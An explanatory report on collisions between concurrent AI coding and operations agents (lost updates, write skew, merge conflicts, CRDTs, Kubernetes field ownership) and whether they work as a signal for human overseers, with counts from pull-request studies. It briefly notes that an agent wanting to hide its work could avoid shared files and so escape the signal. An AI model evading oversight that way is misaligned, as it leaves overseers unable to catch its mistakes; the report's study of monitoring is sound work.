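# Collisions between AI agents editing shared files and systems: do they work as an oversight signal?

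## What is a collision between agents, and why might it tell an overseer anything?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands. Software teams now routinely run several agents at once on the same code, document or cloud service. The agents' shared state is anything that more than one of them can read or change, from a text file to the settings of a running server. A collision happens when one agent's change to that state overwrites, contradicts or blocks another's.

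Engineers have studied such collisions for decades, under the name of concurrency control, because they damage data. They may also matter to people who supervise agents, because a failed merge or a rejected save can draw attention to work that nobody was going to check. Whether an overseer can rely on this depends on how often collisions become visible and how closely they are associated with mistakes.

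### One file, two agents

Suppose a web service takes its connection limit from a configuration file, and the limit is 100. Agent A is assigned to raise it by 30 and agent B to raise it by 20. Both read the file and find 100. B calculates 120 and saves it. A, still using the 100 it read earlier, calculates 130.

In one case, the storage system numbers each version of the file and rejects any save based on an old version. A's save fails, so A reads the file again, finds 120, and writes 150, which is what the two instructions together called for. This is a reported collision, because the failed save leaves an error message and perhaps a line in a log.

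Without the version check, A's save succeeds, the file ends at 130, and B's increase is lost. Both agents report that they have finished. This is a silent overwrite. Up to A's save, the agents behaved exactly as they did with the check, so whether anyone could learn of the collision depended only on the storage.

The arithmetic comes from a database paper, *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995). It defines this fault, the lost update, as a sequence in which one party reads an item, a second party updates it, and the first then updates it based on its earlier read. The paper's example is r1[x=100] r2[x=100] w2[x=120] c2 w1[x=130] c1, where r is a read, w is a write and c is the point at which a party makes its work final. The final value, 130, doesn't show that the second party had written 120.

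Sessions of a coding agent can overwrite each other's changes to their shared settings. The GitHub user lindz0, in *Config file race condition when running multiple CLI sessions simultaneously*, described this happening with two sessions of Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal window. One session added a trusted folder, the other added a permitted web address, and only the later change survived. Each session had read the whole file at startup and wrote the whole file back, so any two edits collided, even if they changed different settings. A similar fault can be much easier to notice. On February 26, 2026, Anthropic released a fix for a fault in its coding agent Claude Code that could corrupt a configuration file and erase the user's login when several copies ran at once. A user who suddenly has to log in again knows that something went wrong but has little idea what.

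Both are race conditions, faults whose outcome depends on the order or timing of concurrent actions. If one agent had finished before the other began, the limit would have reached 150 without any check.

The problem starts with a stale read, in which an agent keeps using a value after someone else has changed it. Agents are prone to this because they are slow. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) splits an agent's operation into a read phase, a generation phase in which the model decides what to do, and a write phase. The generation phase lasts seconds to minutes, and normally nothing locks or rechecks what the agent has read in the meantime. In the paper's constructed example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight reservation. The user then moves the trip to 21 June through another agent, but the first agent still books the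 14th. Every component has worked as built, yet the airline now has a booking for the wrong date, which is outside the shared state.

An agent's read set is the items it has read during a task, and its write set is the items it has changed. *S-Bus* (2026), a design for coordinating agents, records each item an agent has read and the version it received, so that software can later tell whether the agent's information was still current. Conflict checks can easily detect an overlap between two agents' write sets. An overlap between one agent's read set and another's write set can do just as much harm, but many checks ignore it.

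*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case on a live cluster of machines. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty software image. Agent B had to prepare a "canary", a trial copy of one of those services that would later receive a little real traffic. A listed the services before the canary existed. B read the service's image before A repaired it, and built the canary from that faulty image. About two seconds later, A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the right image.

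The write sets in that run did not overlap, because A changed existing services and B created a new one. The canary had no running copies yet, so it would not set off an alarm until the next release sent traffic to it. A's closing check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident A had been asked to fix. This is a collision by the definition above, since A's repair and B's copy contradict each other. A tool that looks for two agents writing to the same place would not find it.

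### Textual, build and semantic conflicts

Agents that write software usually work on separate copies of the code and combine their changes later. They usually submit the changes as a pull request, a proposal to merge them into a code repository after review. A tool such as git, the most widely used system for tracking versions of code, then tries to merge the changes. Two pull requests that each work on their own can still fail when combined.

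*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) sorts these failures into three layers. For example, suppose two agents work from the same copy of code that contains a function, `timeout()`, whose body is `return 30`, meaning 30 seconds.

| Layer | Agent A's edit | Agent B's edit | When the edits meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual conflict | Changes `return 30` to `return 60` | Changes `return 30` to `return 10` | Git stops and marks the line |
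| Build conflict | Makes `timeout` require the name of a service | Adds `wait(timeout())` in another file | Git merges both edits; the compiler rejects B's call |
| Semantic conflict | Changes `return 30` to `return 30000`, to count in milliseconds | Adds `wait(timeout())` in another file, where `wait` counts in seconds | The code merges and compiles, and the program waits more than eight hours |

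Each layer needs a different detector. Git compares lines of text without analyzing their meaning, so it can be wrong in both directions, as Shen and Meng (2021) point out in *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts*. If one branch adds a space to a line and another deletes one, git reports a conflict even though the difference doesn't affect the program. If two branches change the program's logic in incompatible ways on different lines, git applies both edits without warning. A compiler catches the mismatched call in the table's second row, at least in languages that check calls before the program runs. In Python, the mismatch would go undetected until the call was executed.

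Semantic conflicts are the hardest to see because they depend on what each side intended. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023) treats the loss of one side's behaviour change in the merged program as a sign of interference. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) gives an example inspired by a merge in Jsoup, a Java library. The code made two calls to clean up whitespace, and only one was needed. Two developers each set out to remove the redundant call, but they removed different ones, so the merged code compiled and ran but no longer cleaned up whitespace. Each edit was sensible on its own, and only a test that checked for stray spaces would have revealed the problem.

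The layers also come in order. When git stops at a textual conflict, there is no merged program to compile, so any build conflict underneath stays hidden until the textual one is resolved. Xu and colleagues therefore call their counts of textual conflicts a lower bound on the friction between agents. Shen and Meng examined 204 conflicts in 15 open-source projects and found that 79% of the build conflicts were not flagged by any of the automatic approaches they considered. That figure probably makes compilers look worse than they are, because Shen and Meng gathered part of their sample by reading branches that git could not merge, which left no merged program to compile.

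### A by-product of keeping data consistent

The IETF's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, a 2014 web standard from the body that maintains the internet's technical rules, lets a client attach a condition to an update so that the update fails if the target has changed. The stated purpose is to stop one client from accidentally overwriting another's parallel work. Such checks were not built to supervise anyone, and this one does not test whether either client's work is any good.

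The same is true of serializability, the strictest standard in the field. A concurrent run is serializable if its outcome matches what the same agents would have produced by working one at a time, in some order. Lyu and colleagues hold groups of agents to this standard, and it would have ruled out the bad canary. But an agent working alone meets it even if it deletes the wrong customer's records, and so does a group of agents that work one at a time and each make mistakes.

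News of a collision also often goes to the agent rather than to its supervisor. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that refuses a save when the agent's information is out of date. The agent then receives the file's current content, a summary of what has changed, and a list of other items it needs to reread. This is a good way to get the work done, but it lets the agent resolve the collision by itself, and a person will learn of it only if someone keeps the record and checks it.

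Collisions are still worth monitoring, partly because version checks, compilers and test suites already run, so an overseer only has to collect their output. The overseer also doesn't need access to an agent's reasoning, which they may be unable to read or unwilling to trust. As Lyu and colleagues describe these systems, an agent can observe or change the outside world only through its tool calls, the commands it issues to other software. A check on those calls works the same whether the agent's account of itself is accurate, mistaken or dishonest. In the canary case, the two agents honestly reported success, but their reports didn't help anyone find the fault.

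Collisions may also be informative because two agents that write incompatible things have usually acted on incompatible assumptions. If one sets the connection limit to 10 and the other sets it to 1,000, at least one of them has probably misunderstood something. If one edits a file that the other has deleted, they disagree about whether the file should exist. But agents also collide when both are right and happen to be working in the same place, as A and B were when they raised the limit.

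The main weakness of collisions as a signal is that they require overlap. An agent working alone in one part of the system can make serious mistakes without colliding with another agent. The second, more troubling weakness is that a collision can destroy evidence. Suppose B had set the limit to a dangerous value and A's save then replaced it. The file would look fine afterwards, and unless the storage kept old versions, an investigator would have no trace of what B had done or how the service had behaved in between.

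### Five tests for the signal

An overseer deciding how much weight to give collisions needs to know two rates above all. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that produce the signal. Precision is the share of signals that point to a real error. Let p be the share of edits that are faulty, s the chance that a faulty edit collides, and f the chance that a sound one does. Out of all edits, a fraction s·p are faulty and collide, and a fraction f·(1−p) are sound and collide anyway. So

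precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 edits are faulty (p = 5%), and 30% of the faulty edits (s) and 20% of the sound ones (f) collide. That gives 15 collisions from faulty edits and 190 from sound ones. Precision is 15 in 205, or about 7%, hardly better than the 5% from picking edits at random. If s and f were equal, precision would be exactly p, and a collision would give no information about the quality of the work. For a given p, precision depends on the ratio of s to f. With 5% of edits faulty, a faulty edit would have to be 19 times as likely to collide as a sound one for half of all collisions to point to a fault.

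An overseer sees only the collisions that get reported. If the storage reports half of them, regardless of whether the edits were sound, precision in the example stays at 7% while sensitivity drops from 30% to 15%. Silent overwrites then make the overseer miss more errors, but the remaining alarms are as trustworthy as before. Precision changes only if collisions involving faulty edits are more or less likely to go unreported than those involving sound ones.

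The formula also depends on what counts as faulty, which here means an edit that would have been wrong even if the agent had worked alone. By that definition, the lost update to the connection limit is a false alarm because both edits were sound, even though the service ended up with the wrong limit. An overseer who mainly worries about agents damaging each other's work would count it as a correct alarm, and would find collisions far more informative.

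A collision is also more useful to an overseer the sooner it is detected. A refused save shows up within moments, before the change takes effect. A textual conflict may go unnoticed until someone tries to merge, and a semantic one until a test fails or a customer complains. The delay matters most when an agent's actions reach outside the system because, as Khan notes, restoring a file doesn't take back an email or a payment.

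Collisions also differ in how much they reveal about who did what. A textual conflict identifies two branches and the lines on which they disagree, but not which branch is wrong. A compile error or a failed test provides less information. Shen and Meng found that compiling and testing show the symptoms of a conflict but don't directly locate it, so they had to trace the causes by reading the error messages and both sets of edits. After a silent overwrite, a plain file holds only the last writer's version.

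Finally, the signal has to keep working when agents change how they behave. Operators have good reason to reduce collisions, which waste time and money. For instance, Claude Code's feature for running teams of agents instructs them to work on separate sets of files, according to Lyu and colleagues. Such a rule lowers both s and f but leaves p unchanged, so the agents make as many mistakes as before and the overseer hears about fewer of them. An agent that wanted to hide its work could get the same result by avoiding files that others use.

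## When does shared storage report a collision, and when does it stay silent?

In the connection-limit example, the same two saves caused an error in one storage system and a lost update in another. Storage systems differ in what they compare when a change arrives. Some compare nothing, some compare lines of text or version numbers, and a few check whether anything the writer has read is out of date. If the comparison misses a collision, the system doesn't report it. Even when the system does report one, the report often goes to software that just tries again.

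### Plain files and git

When a program saves a whole file, an ordinary file system replaces the old content without checking whether someone else changed the file after the program read it. The program gets the same success code either way.

Git keeps old versions only of committed work. `git add` puts a change into a staging area called the index, and `git commit` records whatever the index holds as a new version. Two agents working in the same directory share one index, so either can commit a change that the other has staged.

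Mikhalev (2026), in *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, measured how often one writer's commit includes another writer's file. The small practitioner's test, published in December, used two scripted writers instead of AI agents. Each writer repeatedly created a new file in its own folder, added it to the index and committed it. With no pause between adding and committing, 400 attempts produced 382 commits, 19 of which contained the other writer's file. With a 200-millisecond pause, 400 attempts produced 333 commits, all of which contained the other writer's file. In a longer run of 2,000 attempts without a pause, 4 files ended up in no commit.

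Git does give one kind of warning. A command that changes the index locks it briefly, and a second command that arrives during the lock fails with an error. Mikhalev's scripts retried after these errors, as a careful agent would. Mixed-up commits rose from 19 in the 400 attempts without a pause to 333 in the 400 with a pause, while lock errors went from 18 to 17. An overseer who counted lock errors would not have noticed the increase in mixed-up commits.

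An agent that issues the two commands separately will usually leave more than 200 milliseconds between them, because the model has to run before the second. An agent that chains them on one line will be closer to the run without a pause. The writers never touched each other's folders, so telling agents to work on separate files would not have prevented these collisions.

When Mikhalev gave each writer its own worktree, a separate directory with its own index and branch, none of the runs had mixed-up commits, lost files or lock errors. Any remaining disagreement appears when someone merges the branches. Git compares each branch with the last version they had in common, which is called a three-way merge. If only one branch has changed a passage, git takes that change. If both have changed it in different ways, git stops and shows both versions, and whoever is running the merge has to choose.

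*Two Writers, One Working Tree*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends worktrees because they let a person review data that would otherwise be lost. They also make failures easier to trace, since a test that fails in one agent's worktree points to that agent's changes. But the post warns that worktrees separate only files, so two agents on one machine may still share a database or network port. If the first agent's test server is already using the port, the second agent may unknowingly run its tests against that server and conclude that its own change works.

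### Locks and optimistic checks

Databases group reads and writes into transactions, which either take effect as a whole or not at all. Traditionally, they keep transactions from interfering with each other by locking the items they use. With a lock on the connection limit, agent B would wait until A had saved 130, then read 130 and write 150. Neither agent's change is lost, and often the only trace of the collision is a delay. An error appears if the wait takes too long, or if two agents each hold a lock that the other needs. The database usually breaks such a deadlock by canceling one of the transactions.

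Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, argued that most locking is unnecessary. If two processes each use one of n equally popular items at a time, they need a lock only about once every n transactions. Yet every transaction has the overhead of locking, even if it only reads, and may have to hold its locks until it ends. Holding locks that long is a bigger burden with agents, because they are slow.

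Their alternative lets every transaction run freely and checks it at the end. During the read phase, the system records the items that the transaction reads and sends its writes to private copies. In the validation phase, the system looks at every transaction that has committed since this one began. In the simplest version, transaction T passes if

(write set of U) ∩ (read set of T) = ∅

for each such transaction U. In other words, nobody has changed anything that T read. If T passes, its private copies replace the public ones. If it fails, the system discards the copies and starts T again.

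This check would have caught the bad canary if the system had counted the list of services as an item. Agent A read the list, and agent B then added a canary to it. B's write set would have overlapped with A's read set, and A would have had to start over with a list that included the canary.

The overseer may still not learn of a collision, because Kung and Robinson designed the scheme to be invisible to users and restart failed transactions automatically. For transactions that fail repeatedly, they proposed counting the failures and eventually locking the whole database so that the transaction could finish. An overseer could log that count.

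Some of the restarts would be false alarms. The system can store only a limited number of old write sets, and a transaction fails automatically if it runs so long that the system no longer has all the write sets needed to check it. Kung and Robinson assumed that such transactions would be very rare, but slow agents could make them common.

### How two agents can break a rule without touching the same item

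Many databases use a check that takes less computation, called snapshot isolation. Each transaction reads from a snapshot of the data from when it started, and the database rejects it only if it and a concurrent transaction both wrote to the same item. This prevents lost updates but allows another fault, write skew, as Berenson and colleagues pointed out in 1995.

*Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) illustrates write skew with a hospital that must keep at least one doctor on call. Suppose two agents manage the roster, and Alice and Bob are both on call. Alice asks agent A for the night off, and Bob asks agent B. Each agent checks the roster, sees two doctors on call, and concludes that one can leave.

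| | Read set | Write set |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Alice, Bob | Alice |
| Agent B | Alice, Bob | Bob |

The agents' write sets don't overlap, so the database accepts both changes and the hospital has no doctor on call. If the agents had worked one after the other, the second would have found only one doctor on the roster and refused the request. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) reduces the pattern to r1[x] r2[y] w1[y] w2[x] c1 c2, in which each transaction overwrites the item the other has read.

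Kung and Robinson's check would reject the second change, because the first agent's write set overlaps with the second agent's read set. Locks would also work if agents had to lock what they read. Each agent's write would then wait for the other's read lock, so the database would have to cancel one agent's change.

Write skew remains possible in new systems. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes an Amazon database that currently offers only snapshot isolation. Its designers note that reads are much more common than writes, and chose to cancel transactions only when writes conflict. They advise customers to design their data so that two transactions that would together break a business rule must write to the same item. The hospital could keep the number of doctors on call in a single row that both agents have to update. But this only protects rules that someone thought of in advance. If two agents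 make incompatible assumptions about something nobody wrote down as a rule, the database will accept both changes.

### Last-writer-wins and version vectors

Some systems keep copies of the same data, called replicas, on several machines and let people change any copy even while the machines can't reach each other. Once the machines reconnect, the system has to handle the different versions.

The simplest rule is that the last writer wins. Each write carries a timestamp, and the system keeps the value with the highest one. Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011), in *A comprehensive study of Convergent and Commutative Replicated Data Types*, call this design ubiquitous. The timestamp can be a time of day, or a counter followed by the machine's identification number, which breaks ties. The losing value disappears from every replica, and the system reports no error.

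This can ruin a program even if the agents work in separate directories. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, August 2026) had pairs of coding agents build a financial ledger in separate workspaces. It then combined their files, keeping the later version wherever both had written a file with the same name. One agent's `server.ts`, the file that starts the program, replaced the other's. In a later check, all 15 combined programs started up, but none passed any of the nine further tests, such as creating an account. Git would probably have reported a conflict in `server.ts`, because both agents had edited the same short starting version.

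Version vectors can tell a collision from an ordinary update. *Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems* (Parker, Popek and colleagues, 1983) introduced this scheme, in which each copy of a file carries a list with one number per replica. Each number counts the updates from that replica that the copy includes. Suppose replicas A and B both store the connection limit, and each has made one update so far.

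| Event | Copy on replica A | Copy on replica B |
|---|---|---|
| The replicas agree, then lose contact | 100, [1,1] | 100, [1,1] |
| Agent A adds 30 | 130, [2,1] | 100, [1,1] |
| Agent B adds 20 a minute later | 130, [2,1] | 120, [1,2] |

When the replicas reconnect, the system compares the vectors entry by entry. If every number in one vector is at least as high as its counterpart in the other, that copy already includes the other's history and can replace it. Here, [2,1] has the higher first entry and [1,2] has the higher second entry. Each copy is missing an update that the other has, so the system reports a conflict. A timestamp rule would keep B's 120, because it is a minute newer, and drop A's 130.

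If B had received A's 130 before adding 20, B's copy would hold 150 with the vector [2,2]. That vector is at least as high as [2,1] in both places, so there would be no conflict. A timestamp rule keeps the newer value in both cases. Shapiro and colleagues note that a single timestamp isn't enough to detect that two writes were concurrent.

The right answer, 150, can't be worked out from the vectors. One option is a multi-value register, which keeps both 130 and 120 until someone chooses between them. Another is to store each change instead of each result, which would give 100 + 30 + 20 = 150 for the connection limit. Parker and colleagues suggest this for bank accounts, where the system can add up the deposits and withdrawals from every copy. Their own system, LOCUS, combined mailboxes and file directories automatically in a similar way. People may never be told about such collisions, and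 Parker and colleagues leave each system's designers to decide how to inform users of conflicts.

Version vectors also report a conflict when two replicas make the same change. Parker and colleagues suggest that some applications should compare the contents before alerting anyone, but they also give an example where that would be a mistake. An account holds $20 million, and both replicas reduce it to $0 while they are out of contact. The copies match, but someone may have withdrawn the money twice.

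Each vector covers a single file, so the method misses write skew. Parker and colleagues describe two transactions that both read files f and g, then one changes f and the other changes g. Each file has changed on only one replica, so neither file's vectors conflict.

### Data that always merges

Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, avoid conflicts by restricting how data can change. They use either operations that give the same result in any order, or a merge rule that gives the same result no matter how often or in what order replicas exchange data. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) calls the resulting guarantee strong eventual consistency, which means that every update eventually reaches every replica, and replicas that have received the same updates are in equivalent states.

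The guarantee doesn't cover whether that state makes sense. Suppose two agents edit a list of permitted web addresses at the same time. Agent A adds address 1 and then removes address 2, while agent B adds address 2 and then removes address 1. If additions take priority over concurrent removals, both addresses end up on the list, even though each agent's last action was to remove one. This couldn't have happened if the agents had worked one at a time, in either order. The designer could also have given priority to removals, or to the machine with the highest network address. As Shapiro and colleagues point out, all of these rules satisfy the guarantee.

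The same thing can happen with text. In the earlier example of a textual conflict, one agent changed `return 30` to `return 60` and another changed it to `return 10`. Git would report a conflict, but a CRDT that works on individual characters would combine the edits. If each agent replaced only the 3, the merged line would read `return 610` or `return 160`, depending on how the system orders the two new digits. Every replica would have the same number and the program would compile, but neither agent had written that value.

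Guaranteed convergence therefore means that no textual conflict is reported, even though the edits can still be incompatible. If two agents insert incompatible versions of a function, both versions stay in the file, and the compiler may reject them later. In other cases, the merged data breaks a rule that no software checks. Shapiro and colleagues give the example of a counter that must not go below zero. Two replicas that both show 1 can each subtract 1, and after merging both show −1. To prevent this, they discuss limiting in advance how much each replica may subtract, or making the replicas coordinate, which CRDTs were meant to avoid.

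### Experiments with coding agents

In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) tested the approach in a shared code document. One agent wrote the outline of a program with TODO markers, and up to five others filled them in. To claim a marker, an agent wrote its name in a last-writer-wins store, waited 50 milliseconds, and checked whether its name was still there. The agent could see that another agent had overwritten its claim only if the rival claim arrived before this check. Pugachev gives 50 milliseconds as the median delay for updates, so some rival claims could have arrived too late.

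The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six small web-programming tasks. Each task had 50 runs with agents working in parallel and 50 with agents working in sequence. None of the 600 runs had a merge failure, but a CRDT always merges concurrent edits by design, so this isn't evidence that the agents' edits were compatible. Parallel work was up to 21% faster than sequential work on some tasks and up to 39% slower on others.

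Pugachev also inspected 60 runs by hand for what the paper calls semantic conflicts, and estimated that they occurred in 5–10% of runs. The paper's examples are duplicate declarations and mismatched types, which are mostly build conflicts in this report's terms because a compiler can find them. The estimate is hard to trust because the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, both higher than the overall estimate.

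In CodeCRDT, an evaluating agent used compiler errors to find these conflicts, then fixed them or flagged them for review. But compiler errors had many other causes. In five of the six tasks, the sequential runs had more errors per thousand characters than the parallel ones (4.60 versus 0.59 for a tic-tac-toe game). An overseer who treated every compiler error as a sign of a collision would mostly have been investigating ordinary mistakes.

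AgentRoom, Cho and Lee's system, also merges files with a CRDT but adds explicit claims. An agent asks to claim a file before writing to it, and gets a conflict error if another agent already holds it. In a version without this error, agents announced their claims in a chat. One of the two runs of that version failed because both agents announced their claims at the same moment and neither noticed the overlap. All seven comparable runs with the claim tool succeeded. The samples are very small, but they fit the idea that an agent is more likely to notice a refused request than a message.

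Cho and Lee tested several arrangements on the ledger task with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another copy of the model graded the results from 0 to 1, and a separate check counted how many of ten functions worked in the running program.

| Arrangement | Average grade | Functions working, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, separate workspaces, later file wins | 0.456 | 1.00 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 3.67 |
| Two agents, CRDT-merged files, no claims | 0.575 | 4.91 |
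| Two agents, full AgentRoom | 0.669 | 5.06 |

Cho and Lee conclude that coordination is what matters, rather than parallel work or the CRDT. The grades support this more than the working programs do. Merging the files with a CRDT gave nearly the same result as the full system, and both did far better than letting the later file overwrite the earlier one.

The paper reports no semantic conflicts in its main set of runs. However, its conflict count seems to rely on a check for unbalanced brackets, which two well-formed but incompatible definitions would pass. In a smaller test with the programming language Rust, Cho and Lee excluded a run in which two files defined the same four data types slightly differently, a kind of disagreement that a CRDT can't detect.

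AgentRoom's claims are also only advisory. An agent can write to a file without claiming it, and the CRDT merges the text as usual. In 65 runs on the ledger task, Cho and Lee found that an average of 11% of changed files had no claim. Runs with at least one unclaimed file received higher grades than runs with none (0.67 against 0.58). Some of the unclaimed writes were useful repairs or filled gaps that a teammate had left, so writing without a claim was not a sign of poor work.

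Cho and Lee couldn't include some runs because the agents had made their claims through a tool whose state nobody had archived. The agents also shared one workspace, so the archive didn't record which agent had made each change. Nobody could later count how often an agent had edited a file that its teammate had claimed. The software had refused conflicting claims while the agents worked, but an overseer who arrived afterward could not have reconstructed what happened.

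### Who owns a setting in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, records which person or program manages each field of a configuration and when they last changed it. *Server-Side Apply*, the official documentation for this feature, describes how each person or program identifies itself as a "field manager" when it applies a configuration.

Suppose a deployment agent has set a service to run 3 copies, and a scaling agent applies a configuration that sets the number to 10. Kubernetes rejects the request with an error that names the field and its current manager. The scaling agent can force the change and take over the field, leave the field out of its configuration, or accept 3 and become a joint manager. If both agents had set the number to 3, they would have shared the field without a conflict, whereas version vectors would have reported one.

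This is more helpful than most collision reports because an overseer learns which two parties disagree and about what. But only "apply" requests produce these reports. If an agent uses an ordinary update, the change goes through and the agent becomes the field's manager. The system also doesn't check what an agent has read, so two agents can still change different fields and together break a rule that covers both.

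Following the official advice for automated programs removes many of the remaining collision reports. Kubernetes relies on controllers, programs that continually adjust a system toward a desired state. Its documentation strongly recommends that controllers always force their changes on objects they own and manage, since they may not be able to resolve a conflict. Kubernetes (2022) similarly explains in a blog post that a controller probably can't determine what to do when someone else wants a different value.

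Forcing changes makes sense for a simple program, but an AI agent could stop and ask a person. If its operator sets it up to force changes as a controller does, no error appears. Kubernetes also deletes the field from the previous manager's entry, so the object no longer shows whose setting the agent overrode. The previous manager will find out only if it applies its own configuration again.

Field ownership can also remove the warnings that a collision used to cause. Strimzi (2026), a project for running the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, adopted it because its software and other programs could get into a loop of undoing each other's changes, which could cause warnings and errors in the affected services. When each program manages only its own fields, the loop and the warnings stop, even if the settings don't make sense together.

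| Design | What it reports | What stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain file writes | Nothing | Every overwrite |
| Shared git checkout and index | Two commands changing the index at the same moment | Commits that include another agent's files; overwritten files |
| Separate worktrees with a three-way merge | Different changes to the same passage, to whoever runs the merge | Build and semantic conflicts; collisions over ports and databases |
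| Locks | A delay or refusal, to the waiting agent | Changes by agents that ignore an advisory lock; joint rules, if reads need no lock |
| Optimistic concurrency control | A change to anything the transaction has read, usually only to software that restarts it | Mistakes based on up-to-date information |
| Snapshot isolation | Concurrent writes to the same item | Write skew |
| Last-writer-wins | Nothing | Every losing write |
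| Version vectors | Concurrent changes to the same file, even identical ones | Write skew across files; conflicts that software resolves automatically |
| CRDTs | Nothing when merging | Incompatible edits, unless a compiler or test catches them |
| Kubernetes server-side apply | The disputed field and its manager, to the agent applying the change | Forced changes; ordinary updates; inconsistent values in different fields |

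## How often do AI agents collide, and over what?

Three studies from 2026 give the most direct counts so far. Two merged pull requests from public GitHub repositories to see which conflicted. The third searched the logs of agents that had shared one workspace. Their main percentages range from about 20% to 42%, but each study counts a different kind of event and divides it by a different total.

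### Pull requests that are open at the same time

Both pull-request studies draw on a public dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. The dataset holds 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened before August 2025. Xu and colleagues used the 33,596 pull requests from its 2,807 better-known repositories.

In this sample, 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same agent, meaning the same product, such as two sessions of Codex. Ten very active repositories supplied 91.4% of all pairs. To keep them from dominating the results, the researchers tested only one same-agent pair from each of 625 repositories and one cross-agent pair from each of the 122 repositories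 that had any.

For each pair, their software ran git's three-way merge. Of the 601 same-agent pairs they could test, 119 had a textual conflict (19.8%, 95% confidence interval 16.8% to 23.2%). Of the 115 cross-agent pairs, 48 had one (41.7%, interval 33.1% to 50.9%).

In 57.6% of the conflicts that git reported, both branches had changed the same part of a file. In 26.8%, one branch had changed a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1%, each had added its own version of a file with the same name. Source code made up 84.4% of the 1,646 files in conflict, and manifests and lockfiles, which list the outside software that a program needs, made up only 3.9%. Some pairs conflicted over a great many files, so they weigh heavily in these percentages. When each conflicting pair is counted once, 66.5% had conflicts in source code and 19.2% in a manifest or lockfile.

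### Why the gap between same-agent and cross-agent pairs may mislead

The two groups of pairs come largely from different repositories, so the difference in their conflict rates doesn't establish that agents from different companies get in each other's way. Projects that attract several kinds of agent may just be busier, and their pull requests would then conflict more often whoever wrote them.

A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), compared same-agent and cross-agent pairs in the 60 repositories that had a testable pair of each kind. In those repositories, 28.3% of same-agent pairs and 43.3% of cross-agent pairs conflicted. The comparison depends on the 21 repositories where only one of the two pairs conflicted. It was the cross-agent pair in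 15 and the same-agent pair in 6. If the kind of pair made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time.

The conflict rate between different agents also depends on which agents are involved. The researchers predicted a cross-agent rate of 37.4% from how often each agent's pull requests conflict with others by the same agent, which is not far below the 41.7% they measured. They now say they do not claim that mixing vendors causes more conflicts.

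The follow-up also shows that in 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs (47.3%), the two pull requests had not changed any of the same files, so the conflict was not really between the two agents. Suppose agent A starts from Monday's version of the code and edits `limits.py`. On Tuesday, someone else's edit to `limits.py` goes into the main branch. On Wednesday, agent B starts from the main branch and edits only `README.md`. Git compares both branches with Monday's version, the last one they have in common, and B's branch contains Tuesday's edit as well as B's own. Git therefore reports a conflict over `limits.py`, which B never touched.

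To check this explanation, the researchers applied each pull request's own edits directly to the common version. This worked for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. So at least 29% of the 167 conflicts were not collisions between the two agents' own edits. Some deletions that looked like agents disagreeing about whether a file should exist may have been inherited in the same way. An overseer who saw one of these conflicts would learn that A's branch was out of date, which is useful, but would have no reason to question B's work.

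Two pull requests that edit the same file usually merge without a textual conflict. Subramanian and colleagues replayed 5,936 pairs that shared a source file and in which both pull requests eventually reached the main branch. Only 21.1% had a textual conflict. The rate rose from 5.0% for pairs with one shared source file to 24.0% for pairs with six or more. Among 577,045 pairs open at the same time, only 7.38% changed any file in common, and about a third of those shared only documentation, settings and similar files.

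Agents can also duplicate each other's work without touching the same files. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of them had no file in common. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected agent pull requests and found that maintainers had turned down 142 because another pull request already made the same change. Git reports a conflict between such duplicates only if their edits clash.

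### One pull request against the main branch

In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tested each pull request against its base branch, the branch it was meant to merge into. Of the 107,026 pull requests they could test, 29,609 (27.67%) conflicted. The median conflicting pull request had conflicts in two files.

This rate can't be compared directly with the 19.8% for same-agent pairs, because it covers conflicts with everything that has entered the base branch since the pull request began, whether from people, simple bots or AI agents. Only some of these conflicts are collisions between agents, and the paper doesn't estimate how many.

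The sample also leaves out every merged pull request, because git keeps no record of conflicts that someone resolved before merging. The remaining pull requests, about 15% of AIDev, were either still open or closed without merging. An abandoned pull request can fall further behind the base branch, and a conflict may be the reason nobody merged it. The 27.67% conflict rate is therefore probably higher than the rate for agent pull requests in general.

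Small changes conflicted much less often than larger ones. Ogenrwot and Businge sorted the pull requests into ten groups by the number of lines added and deleted. In the group with a median of 2 lines, about 9.9% conflicted. The rate was close to 30% at a median of 25 lines, leveled off at 32–33% for medians between 46 and 185 lines, and fell slightly for the largest changes. This is a problem for an overseer who relies on collisions, because a two-line edit to a password check or a connection limit can do a lot of damage and is among the least likely to conflict.

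The agents also differed by a factor of two:

| Agent | Pull requests tested | Share in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 73,856 | 31.85% |
| Claude Code | 779 | 25.93% |
| Devin | 8,241 | 22.85% |
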